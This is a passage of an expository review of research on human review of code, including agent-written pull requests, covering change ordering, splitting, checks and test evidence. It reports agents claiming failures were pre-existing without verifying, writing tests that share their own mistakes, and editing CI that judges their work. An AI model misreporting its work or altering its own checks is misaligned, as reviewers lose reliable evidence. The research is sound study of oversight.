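*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested the memory explanation more directly. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed one small change and two large ones to jEdit, a text editor for programmers. The small change showed 31 lines of new code, and the large ones showed 490 and 233. Together they contained 22 defects, most of them planted. Six of the 22 were delocalised. Afterwards, 45 participants took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing arithmetic.

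People with higher memory scores found more of the delocalised defects (a rank correlation of 0.24, p = 0.019). The correlation was practically zero for the other defects, and memory scores did not predict the total number of defects found, contrary to the hypothesis. The correlation for delocalised defects is modest, and time spent reviewing was a stronger predictor. However, memory scores were correlated only with finding the defects for which a link was expected in theory, so a general difference in ability is a less likely explanation.

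The experiment also provides some evidence that people find fewer mistakes in larger changes. Of the participants, 76% found a pair of swapped arguments in the small change, while only 32% to 40% found each mistake of the same kind in a large one. The mistakes were in different code, so differences in how hard they were to spot may explain some of the gap.

If working memory limits reviewers, showing them the parts of a change in a better order should help. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* (2017), proposed a theory of good orders. Its main rules are to put related parts as close together as possible and to provide information before the reader needs it. Closeness has priority when the rules conflict. In the experiment, each participant saw one large change in a better order according to the theory and the other in a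 worse one. Each of the three groups had a different pair of orders.

| Comparison | People | Better order, median defects per hour | Worse order, median defects per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst, each file kept together | 18 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Best against worst, files broken up | 18 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Worst with files kept together against worst with files broken up | 14 | 11.9 | 12.1 |

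None of these differences was statistically significant, and in the second group the averages went the other way (9.4 against 9.8). The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but analysed three much smaller groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants could also scroll and search as they liked, so they didn't have to follow a bad order. They did notice the difference, with 26 rating the change in the worse order as more complicated and 13 saying the opposite.

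Of the 37 people who dropped out during a large review, 23 were looking at one of the worst orders. About two-thirds of the orders in the design were of that kind, so chance would produce roughly the same number, and the result is little evidence that bad orders drive people away.

### Splitting a change by purpose

Developers call a change tangled when it mixes several purposes. Splitting it goes further than reordering it, because each part gets its own title and the reviewer sees one part at a time. The combined pull request in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* added new behaviour for an enemy in a Pac-Man-style game and a refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Fourteen of the 28 participants reviewed the two parts separately.

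Each person had three planted defects to find, so each group could have made 42 detections. Reviewers of the combined change made 20 (48%) and reviewers of the split change made 17 (40%). With so few people, the data are compatible with anything from a drop in recall of about 26 percentage points due to splitting to a rise of about 12. The reviews took about the same time, averaging 14.2 minutes for the combined change and 13.4 for the split one.

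The two groups differed more in how many false alarms they raised. Reviewers of the combined change raised six and reviewers of the split change raised one, a difference the researchers report as significant (p = 0.03). The reported averages and spreads imply that seven different people raised these false alarms. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the result is suggestive at best.

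Screen recordings showed that reviewers with the split change more often opened other files to see how the changed code fitted in, which may explain the result. All but three of them did so repeatedly. One reviewer in the combined group objected that only one class used a certain method, but opening other classes in the same family would have shown that they used it too.

This may also be why splitting could reduce false alarms without improving recall. Looking up the surrounding code lets a reviewer dismiss a mistaken suspicion, but it helps less with flaws the reviewer never suspected. The change was also only about 100 lines long, so reviewing it all at once may not have strained anyone's attention. Fewer false alarms would still be useful, particularly with a coding agent, which might respond to a mistaken comment by changing correct code.

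Splitting can also hide a flaw. Suppose the shop's agent redefines `subtotal` as the price before discounts and adds free shipping based on it. In a single diff, a careful reviewer can compare the new definition with the new rule. If the agent submits two pull requests, the first looks like harmless cleanup, and the use of `subtotal` in the second seems correct to anyone who hasn't seen the first. Two reviewers might each see only one of the pull requests, and even a single reviewer may have forgotten the definition by the next day. The memory results suggest that splitting would make defects of this kind the hardest to catch, but none of these experiments measured that effect.

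### Grouping functions that call each other

A tool can also keep connected pieces together while still dividing a large change into smaller units. Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026), in *CG-Diff*, built a viewer that arranges a pull request by its call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Suppose a larger change to the shop edits five functions. `checkout` calls `shipping_cost`, which calls `order_subtotal`. `print_invoice` also calls `order_subtotal`, and `log_visit` has no connection to the rest. The tool would proceed as follows:

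1. It draws an arrow from each changed function to every changed function that it calls.
2. It finds the entry points, which are the changed functions that no other changed function calls. Here they are `checkout`, `print_invoice` and `log_visit`.
3. From each entry point it follows the arrows and collects every function it reaches, without revisiting any.
4. It displays each collection as a group, with callers above the functions they call, and lists the groups with the most changed lines first.

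The reviewer would see three groups. The first contains `checkout`, `shipping_cost` and `order_subtotal`, so the free-shipping rule appears right above the definition it depends on, even if they are in different files. The second contains `print_invoice` and `order_subtotal` again, and the third contains only `log_visit`. Extra rules group methods of the same class and attach changed imports and global variables to the function that uses them most. Taken literally, step 2 would miss two changed functions that call only each other, because neither is an entry point.

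The graph includes only changed functions. In the original free-shipping example, the agent did not change the definition of `subtotal`, so the graph would not have shown it.

In many pull requests, calls connect few of the changed functions, which leaves the tool little to group. Gyawali and colleagues analysed 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects that changed at least one function. In the median pull request, calls connected 30% of the changed functions, and in 39.6% of pull requests they connected at least half. The first author alone then examined 116 calls in 15 well-connected pull requests and judged that a reviewer would need to read the called function in 110 cases. In 58 of those, the function was in a different file from its caller, so a file-by-file view would separate the two.

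A call between two functions also doesn't show that they were edited for the same purpose. *Atomizer* (2026), which presents an AI method for splitting changes, warns that grouping by code dependencies can join edits that are structurally linked but unrelated in meaning. In the shop example, the agent might have edited `order_subtotal` only to correct a rounding error on invoices, but the edit would still appear under `checkout`.

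Three professional engineers and four academic researchers tried CG-Diff. Each spent up to 25 minutes reviewing one pull request on GitHub and another in CG-Diff, thinking aloud. With CG-Diff, participants got an overview sooner and relied less on searching and scrolling. One used the list of groups as a table of contents. Another searched for a definition on GitHub for a long time and gave up. But the repeated functions in CG-Diff confused one participant, who couldn't tell whether the code itself was repetitive, and another thought some changes were missing.

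This study can't show whether grouping helps people catch flaws, because the researchers planted no defects and told participants that the number of issues they found was not the point. A clearer overview might help reviewers find more flaws, or it might make them feel they understand a change before they have checked it. Seven people are also too few to compare speed reliably, and all were new to both the tool and the code. After each review, participants summarised the pull request and proposed how to split it. The results were comparable for the two tools, which hints that easier navigation did not improve understanding much.

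### Dividing an agent's work into a series

Agents' changes often seem to need splitting. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejection. The simplest remedy is to divide the work before the agent writes any code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes experienced programmers, including Armin Ronacher and Mitchell Hashimoto, who give their agents tasks small enough to review.

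Dividing a finished change is harder, because some edits only work together. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, give the example of a program that looks up its default storage system by name in a list. A coding agent replaces the `local` entry with `sqlite` and changes the default from `local` to `sqlite`. If only one edit is applied, the program looks for a name that isn't in the list and crashes.

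The tool RucTangle uses an AI agent to sort a patch's edits by purpose into ordered steps. It then applies the steps one at a time and checks that the project's tests still load, though not that they pass. If they don't load, it reorders, regroups or merges the steps. In a trial on 131 agent-written patches with a median of 350 added lines, RucTangle produced a median of eight steps per patch, and the tests loaded after every step. When each file was made a separate step instead, the tests failed to load at one or more points in 27.5% of the patches.

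Jiang and colleagues tested the benefit on AI models that had to repair a known failure, not on human reviewers, who must first notice that something is wrong. With the divided history, one model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and another's from 30.8% to 36.0%. Of four further models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. The tool also showed the models which step had probably caused the failure, so splitting alone may not explain the gains.

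For human reviewers, this evidence favours splitting an agent's change by purpose rather than at a fixed number of lines. A refactoring and a new feature can usually go into separate pull requests, while a changed definition should stay with the new code that relies on it. Baum and Schneider similarly argue for leaving changes at their "smallest natural size", because each should make sense on its own and very small reviews cause overhead and duplicate work. If connected parts have to be split across a series, the same person should preferably review all of them and check the combined diff before any part is merged. A team should allow for the extra time this check takes when deciding how finely to split the work.

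## What passing and failing checks do to a reviewer's judgement

A reviewer usually sees whether the checks passed before reading the diff. In the free-shipping example, every check passes, although the code gets 50-euro orders and some discounted orders wrong. Passing checks might spare the reviewer from looking for mistakes that the checks have ruled out, or they might lead the reviewer to assume that no mistakes remain. The most direct evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people program with an agent whose mistakes sometimes passed the checks.

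### Silent defects and visible failures

Each participant completed six short Python tasks. In each one they asked the agent to write a single function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run a set of checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants had to obtain a pass before they could hand off their work. The experimenters controlled what the agent first delivered:

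| Agent's code | Check result | In the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | Totals are right |
| Silent defect | Pass | Refunds are ignored |
| Visible failure | Fail, with a comment exposing the problem | The result is empty |

Every participant encountered each of these once in a first round of three tasks and once in a second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

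Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable records, or 39%. A reviewer only has to recognise a defect. In four more tasks the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it, so participants recognised about 45% overall.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left the defect unresolved (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round). Time was a better indicator, since resolved tasks took nearly twice as long as unresolved ones. Participants also had some sense of their own effort. The 16 who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task they got right.

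More skilled programmers seemed to resolve more silent defects. Advanced programmers resolved 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Where the checking stopped

In the billing task, the agent had to total each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The silently defective version treated a refund as a cancellation, so it ignored the refund instead of subtracting it. With some invented amounts, three tests that a participant might try would give these totals:

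| Test | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Approved charge of 30, cancelled charge of 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Approved charge of 30, refund of 30 | 0 | 30 |

Only the third test can reveal the fault. The second is sensible to try, since the requirements include cancellations, but the faulty code handles them correctly. After running the third test, the participant still has to notice that 30 is the wrong answer, correct the refund logic and run the test again.

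Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |
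| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than look at the passing result, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. One participant ran the test cases and the checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. A third, however, noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and lowercase letters as the same, tested that, and saw the code fail.

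An approval from these participants was weak assurance, but they resolved nearly two-fifths of the defects that the checks could not reveal. When they failed, it was mostly because they directed their effort poorly, not because they made none. These results count against the strongest claims about human review, such as the argument in *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, that people rubber-stamp agents' code because it looks correct and the tests pass, and that their review gives no real assurance.

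The 39% also depends heavily on which defects the experimenters chose. Nine of twelve participants resolved the billing defect, but only one of twelve resolved a defect in code that merged overlapping class times. That code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged classes that ran back to back. This is the same kind of boundary mistake as in the free-shipping example. Participants spent longer on this defect than on the billing defect (8.7 minutes against 6.1), and their average confidence was 4.08 out of 5.

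### The next task after a visible failure

Visible failures were much easier. Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified them, but give no resolution rate. A high rate would not be surprising, because nobody could hand off a task until the checks passed. A comment also pointed out the problem, and the defects were crude, such as returning nothing.

The table groups the silent defects by where they came in a round, to help show whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next piece of work. The number of people in the first row and the count of 14 follow from the reported totals and percentages.

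| Position of the silent defect | People | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round's visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Immediately after it | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After it, with a correct task in between | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The counts add up to 27, not 28, so one of the reported figures must be slightly wrong. The difference between the last two rows was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a failure briefly restores reviewers' scrutiny and that a single success weakens it again.

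This may be right, but the bottom row rests on six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The first row makes it harder to interpret. If a failure sharpens attention, people should do clearly better right after one than before one, but a difference of 50% against 39% could easily be chance in groups of this size. The poor result after a correct task stands out, and it fits better with success making people complacent than with failure making them alert. The first row is also an imperfect baseline, because half of its tasks came from the second round, when everyone had already met a visible failure.

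Feedback may have had a larger effect than failing checks. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checking in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. One participant began to suspect a trap in the questions after unexpectedly failing a first-round task. Practice may also have helped. The first-round figure is probably the better guide for reviewers who have no particular reason to expect a trap.

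### No group worked without checks

The experiment can't show whether passing checks caused people to miss the silent defects, because every participant had checks in every task. Without checks, the same people might have resolved more defects, because no passing result would have reassured them, or fewer, because they would have spent their time on basic mistakes. Comparing silent defects with visible failures doesn't help, because they differed in the comment and the defect itself as well as the check result.

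The setting differed from ordinary review in ways that could push the result in either direction. Participants had commissioned the code, knew the requirements and could edit whatever they disliked, which should make defects easier to catch than in a stranger's finished pull request. They had also been warned against relying on the checks, which they knew were basic. But because they needed a pass before handing off, they may have felt that the work was finished once the checks passed. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth as much effort as important work.

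*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) has the kind of comparison group missing here, although it didn't vary test results. It compared people whose editor continuously displayed the values their program was producing with people who had to inspect those values themselves. In the second group, three people accepted a suggestion for counting pairs of letters that was mostly correct but mishandled ties, and one of them had never run the code. Three people in that group relied too little on good suggestions because they struggled to see what the code did. This suggests that reviewers benefit from seeing how a program behaves, which a pass or fail result doesn't show.

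An experimenter could isolate the effect of a pass by giving reviewers the same mix of correct and silently faulty changes and randomly showing either a pass or no result. Counting both hits and false alarms would show whether a pass only makes reviewers more willing to accept changes, which leaves sensitivity (d′) unchanged, or makes them read less carefully, which lowers it. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants damaged correct code or wrongly suspected it, so their results can't distinguish the two effects.

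### Build results and review comments in older projects

Researchers looked for signs of this effect in project records long before agents wrote much code. Rahman and Roy (2017), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, analysed 578,000 automated builds of pull requests from more than 1,000 open-source projects. They conclude that passed builds encourage more people to join reviews than failed builds do, possibly because reviewers prefer to spend time on code that already works. This would be good news, as it suggests that reviewers pay more attention to code that has passed its checks, rather than treating the pass as a substitute for review.

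Their counts do not support the conclusion well. Passed builds have the most reviews mainly because most builds pass:

| Build result | Builds | With review comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 164,174 | 41.0% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 39,025 | 41.3% |
| Errored | 78,991 | 27,262 | 34.5% |

The comments counted for each build are also generally those made since the previous build, so they can't be a reaction to its result. A second analysis avoids this problem by looking at the build before the comments changed. The comments changed after a pass in 5,677 pull requests and after a failure in 2,316, a ratio of about 2.5 to one. But passed builds outnumber failed ones by more than four to one in the dataset, so a failure may be more likely than a pass to start a discussion.

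In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) compared 685 GitHub projects before and after they adopted Travis CI, a continuous integration service. Discussion of pull requests decreased after adoption, by about one review comment per pull request according to a summary by Khatami and Zaidman (2023) in *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development*. The number of times authors updated their pull requests did not explain the decrease. Cassee and colleagues infer that developers do the same amount of work with less communication because the checks replace some of the discussion.

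The steady number of updates supports this interpretation, because authors would presumably have had fewer changes to make if reviewers had simply become careless. But failing checks can also prompt updates, so reviewers might have requested fewer corrections while the checks prompted more, leaving the total about the same. The lost comment could have been a reminder to run the tests or a question about the logic, and review would be worse only if it was the question.

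### Developers' own accounts

In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2023) surveyed 450 contributors to 73 open-source projects and sorted 578 statements about continuous integration (CI) and code review. In 58% of the statements, contributors said that CI influences review, most often through automation. Another 51 statements described CI as a filter for pull requests that break the build, and 43 mentioned greater confidence.

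Some of these contributors used CI to decide when to start reading. One said their project did not start a review until the checks passed, and another said automatic style checks left more time for architecture and logic. Others seemed to rely on the result for part of the review. One was more confident that a passing pull request worked, so they focused more on code quality than on checking the logic. Another summarised the process as "If CI is green and PR looks sane, merge." A dissenter said CI gives reviewers only "one bit of information" and that they should still read the code carefully.

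In more recent interviews about coding agents, developers describe relying even more on tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. One had agents run agreed test cases and show the results, because these were easier to review than the code. Another thought people could ignore the source code entirely if they reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. But one developer read and approved every line, partly because colleagues depended on knowing exactly how the code worked.

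The researchers call such rules of thumb "necessary adaptations" rather than lazy shortcuts. Agents produce more code than people can read closely, so reviewers need some way to save effort. Interviews with 17 people can't show how common this rule of thumb is or how many defects it lets through.

### Efficient division of labour or misplaced reliance

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, which can mean approving plausible code without enough scrutiny, from under-reliance, which can mean rejecting useful work despite sufficient evidence. By these definitions, a reviewer who looks less at the logic after the checks pass may be acting reasonably, depending on what the checks have ruled out.

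A project can benefit from CI even if its reviewers become worse at finding what the checks miss. Suppose 100 proposed changes are faulty, the checks would catch 60 of them, and a reviewer working without checks finds half of any group of faulty changes.

| Arrangement | Faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 50 |
| Checks, then a reviewer who still finds half of the rest | 20 |
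| Checks, then a reviewer who finds only a quarter of the rest | 30 |
| Checks alone | 40 |

Although the relaxed reviewer in the third row has lost half of their recall, the project still merges far fewer faulty changes than it did before it had checks. In a study of GitHub projects, Vasilescu, Yu and their colleagues found that teams using CI could integrate more outside contributions with no observable loss of code quality. This is evidence that adopting CI is worthwhile overall, but not that reviewers stayed as careful as before, because the checks could have filtered out enough faulty changes to hide a decline.

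When an agent writes the code, it can run the available tests and correct its work until they pass, before any person sees the change. The 60 faults that the checks can catch are then mostly gone by the time review begins, so the reviewer mainly helps by finding the other 40. In the third row, 50% more faulty changes get through than in the second, and the reviewer sees the same passing checks in both cases.

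Reviewers have the least reason to rely on passing checks when the agent has also edited those checks. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents changed both a program and the configuration that builds, tests or deploys it. Between 43% and 56% of these were merged without human inspection. The paper argues that if an agent changes the CI pipeline, a pass is not independent evidence that the build is sound. That is too strong for a harmless edit, such as a change to when the tests run, but someone has to read the edit to know that it is harmless.

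The most reasonable division is to rely on checks for what they test and have reviewers concentrate on the remaining requirements. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) wanted something similar, with AI-written pull requests validated beyond CI before they invested effort in reviewing them. The tasks with silent defects show why this is hard in practice, since participants looked for further evidence in most of them but often in the wrong place. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could explain what a pass establishes and point out requirements that no check has tested. For the shop, such a tool might report that no test used an order of exactly 50 euros. They did not test whether this would help, and an incomplete list of gaps could falsely reassure a reviewer who trusted it.

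## How much a passing test says about agent-written code

It makes sense to rely on a passing test only if flawed code would probably have failed it. The strength of the evidence depends on how often flawed changes pass compared with how often correct ones do. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, these two rates can be so close that a pass is almost no evidence that the code is correct.

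### Updating on a pass

A pass changes the odds of a flaw, the ratio of flawed changes to correct ones, as follows:

odds of a flaw after a pass = odds before × P(pass if flawed) ÷ P(pass if correct)

Suppose that 30% of an agent's changes are flawed, and that 60% of flawed changes and 98% of correct ones pass the checks. Out of 100 changes, 18 of the 30 flawed ones and 68.6 of the 70 correct ones pass, so about 21% of passing changes are flawed. A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass in this example. Twelve flawed changes fail but only 1.4 correct ones do, so about 90% of failing changes are flawed.

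A check that passes equally often on flawed and correct code multiplies the odds by one, which leaves the 30% unchanged. In the free-shipping example, both of the agent's tests pass whether or not the code handles the 50-euro boundary correctly. A test with an order of exactly 50 euros would catch that flaw, but it would not check discounts. The 80-euro test fails on the shop's original code, which charged everyone postage, so passing it shows that the agent added free shipping in some form.

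Adding tests helps only if they can catch flaws that the existing ones miss. A second check with the same rates would lower the share of flawed changes from 21% to about 14% if it catches 40% of the flawed changes that passed the first. If it misses the same flaws as the first, the share stays at 21%, however many tests the agent lists in its description.

### Checks that would have passed anyway

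In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how often an agent's own checks could have detected the bug it was fixing. They ran an agent using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol 643 times on 110 reported bugs from 64 projects. Whenever the agent ran a check after its first edit, they saved the command and the state of the code. They then separated the agent's test files from its changes to the program and reran each check on the original buggy code, the agent's version and the developer's fix.

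The table covers the 2,548 checks that passed for the agent and gave usable results on all three versions.

| On the buggy code | On the developer's fix | What the agent's pass shows | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The agent's code avoids a failure caused by the bug | 1,007 (39.5%) |
| Fails | Fails | The behaviour changed, but the check would reject the developer's fix | 370 (14.5%) |
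| Passes | Passes | The agent broke nothing that this check covers | 1,141 (44.8%) |
| Passes | Fails | Nothing reliable, because the check contradicts the developer's fix | 30 (1.2%) |

The last two rows add up to 46.0% of the passes, and none of those passes showed whether the agent had fixed the bug. Xu and Wu give the example of a date-formatting function that handles regional settings wrongly. An agent edits the function and tests only that it returns a string, which it also did before the edit.

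Such checks can still reveal accidental damage, and most runs also included at least one check that detected the bug. But in 23.8% of the runs where the researchers gave no feedback, the agent submitted a patch whose comparable passing checks would all have passed on the buggy code too. On a shared set of 20 tasks, this rate was 18.9% for gpt-5.6-sol and 40.5% for a related model, gpt-5.6-terra. The size of this difference is uncertain because each model had at most 40 runs, but a rate measured for one model may not apply to another.

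The researchers also tried telling the agent, after each pass, whether the same check passed on the buggy code. With this feedback, 13.6% of runs relied entirely on uninformative passes, compared with 21.4% when the agent received only a general reminder to consider whether its checks were relevant. The share of bugs it fixed hardly changed (66.8% against 66.0%). Although the feedback didn't noticeably improve the code, it improved the evidence, which would help someone who has to judge the code from that evidence.

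A team can make the most important part of this comparison without a reference solution by running the new tests on the code from before the change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes this step and requires the agent's tests to fail on the original code. The benchmark is from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Tests for new features meet this requirement easily, because a test that calls a new function fails on code that doesn't have that function yet. The 80-euro test would also meet it while missing both flaws in the free-shipping change.

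### Agents' own tests against hidden tests

Results from longer tasks are more discouraging. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features, each in two to ten stages. In the reference solutions, the median stage changed 426 lines of source code. The agents could test their work however they liked. After each stage, the researchers ran hidden tests of the new behaviour and did not show the agents the results.

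The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of these stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' own tests passed in about 70% of stages that failed the hidden tests and about 77% of stages that passed them, so a pass lowered the odds of a flaw by only about 9%. At those rates, if 30% of an agent's changes were flawed, 28% of the changes that passed its own tests would be flawed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, the hidden tests passed in 68.6% of stages that ended with its own tests passing and 68.1% of those that ended with them failing.

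Whether the previous stage had passed its hidden tests predicted the next stage's result much better than the agent's own tests did. When the previous stage had passed, 70.2% of next stages also passed their hidden tests, rising only to 71.3% when the agent's own tests passed. When the previous stage had failed, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. A reviewer of the third pull request in a series may therefore learn more from rechecking the first two than from the latest passing tests.

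Failures were also hard to interpret. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before, but in only 23 of those 321 had it run the same test on the code it started from. Some of the explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failure passed the hidden tests. Running the failing test on the starting code would show whether the failure was already there.

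These rates may not carry over to ordinary pull requests. The agents chose their own tests, worked without a project's CI, and kept building on their own uncorrected mistakes. About 18% of the failing stages failed because the hidden tests did not compile with the agent's code, often due to a missing or mismatched name.

### How code and tests come to share a mistake

Missed requirements explain only some of the failures. According to AI judges that read the records, the agents' checks exercised every acceptance criterion in 68.4% of stages, but only 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues examined 60 failures in which the earlier work was sound and the agent's own tests had covered every criterion and passed. The specifications stated what the hidden test expected in 34 of these failures and implied it in another 12. The hidden tests were therefore mostly fair,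 and the agents had tested the right features but with incomplete or wrong expectations.

In the free-shipping example, for instance, suppose the agent misreads "50 euros or more" as "more than 50 euros" and writes `> 50`. It then uses the code to decide what to test, finds a boundary at 50, and adds a test that expects postage to be charged on a 50-euro order. The test uses the input that could reveal the flaw, but it passes because its expected result comes from the same misreading. If a developer later corrects the code, this test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

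In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how writing tests after the code affects the share of faults they detect. They collected faulty AI-written solutions to short Python problems and had five AI models write tests for them. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation, after the faulty code, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone.

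Both rates are low, partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to expose. If 30% of changes are flawed, every change with an undetected fault passes, and correct code passes 98% of the time, then about 27% of the changes that pass are flawed when tests are written after the code, and about 25% when tests are written from the description.

Even in a new conversation, models that received both the description and the faulty code detected about 13 percentage points fewer faults than those that received only the description. They did hardly better than models that received only the code. A second agent that reads the first one's code before writing tests may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes, even though the tests appear independent.

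Coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, averaged 95% to 99% for each model whether the tests were written after the code or from the description alone, so a reviewer could not have used it to spot the problem. A prompting method that made Claude Haiku 4.5 check its own tests nearly doubled their number, but they still detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Tests written with the code in view often triggered the fault without detecting it, probably because their expected results were wrong, although the researchers did not check those results directly. The coding problems were short and most of the models were small, so the exact rates may not hold for the strongest agents working in large projects.

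A pass can be even weaker evidence that code is correct when an agent keeps revising the code until the tests pass. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, relay an experiment on 449 repair tasks with AI-written tests. Among patches that passed those tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed tests that the models had not seen. After revision, each model had 22 more patches that passed the AI-written tests, but the number of passing patches that failed the unseen tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. Revision therefore produced some additional good patches, but most of the extra passes were misleading.

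### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed

A project's own developers are less likely to write tests that repeat the agent's misreading, but code that passes their tests may still be unfit to merge. Of the 296 AI-written pull requests in METR's study, 265 had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests.

The four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, and reviewed the patches on GitHub in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue arose. Instead of showing them CI results, METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests, and asked them not to reject a patch for lacking tests.

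The maintainers' merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, and METR concludes that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. The 24.2-point gap accounts for the maintainers' strictness. They accepted 68% of human-written patches, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, which would turn a 34% acceptance rate into a score of 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

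The gap includes rejections for code quality as well as for missed bugs. The agents had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. The agents used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and newer models may do better.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has more recent results. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and wrote the grading criteria. A solution gets zero if it violates any criterion that would block a merge, and otherwise earns a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. On the previous version, which required smaller changes and had fewer blocking criteria, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%. Because no solution can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met every blocking criterion.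 The actual share is probably higher, so these scores should not be read as merge rates.

Some of these criteria concern flaws that a narrow test would miss, such as fixing a bug in one part of the program and leaving the same bug in a similar part. Others concern design, which tests of behaviour can't assess. Lu and colleagues describe a task that required all of a program's warnings to be printed through a single function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the message will be split, so this counts as a reason not to merge in the benchmark.

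### Tests that reject correct code

The formula also depends on how often correct code passes. Suppose the checks in the first calculation were so strict that only 70% of correct changes passed, instead of 98%. Of the changes that passed, 27% would be flawed, instead of 21%. A failure would lose even more of its value as evidence, because 21 correct changes would fail along with the 12 flawed ones, and only 36% of failing changes would be flawed.

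Overly strict tests are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some of these tasks have hidden tests that reject working code, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Strict tests can also favor models that saw the problems during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that these models were more likely to succeed because they knew details that the tests required but the task descriptions left out.

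METR found fewer wrongful rejections. Maintainers reviewed patches that the grader had rejected and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. The sample is small, and people had already screened those tasks for unfair tests.

Making tests stricter can add to the problem. Wu and colleagues describe a project that strengthened the tests for 500 SWE-bench tasks and then found that, in 53 of them, new tests were tied to particular behaviour of the official fix. The agents' own checks often had a similar weakness. In Xu and Wu's study, 1,377 checks failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's code, but 26.9% of them would have rejected the developer's fix. If a team merges such a check, the check may later block a correct change.

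Lu and colleagues check for both kinds of error before using a task. The task's author tries to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one to see whether it fails. A team could do the same for tests of important features, such as payments.

### What a test report should include

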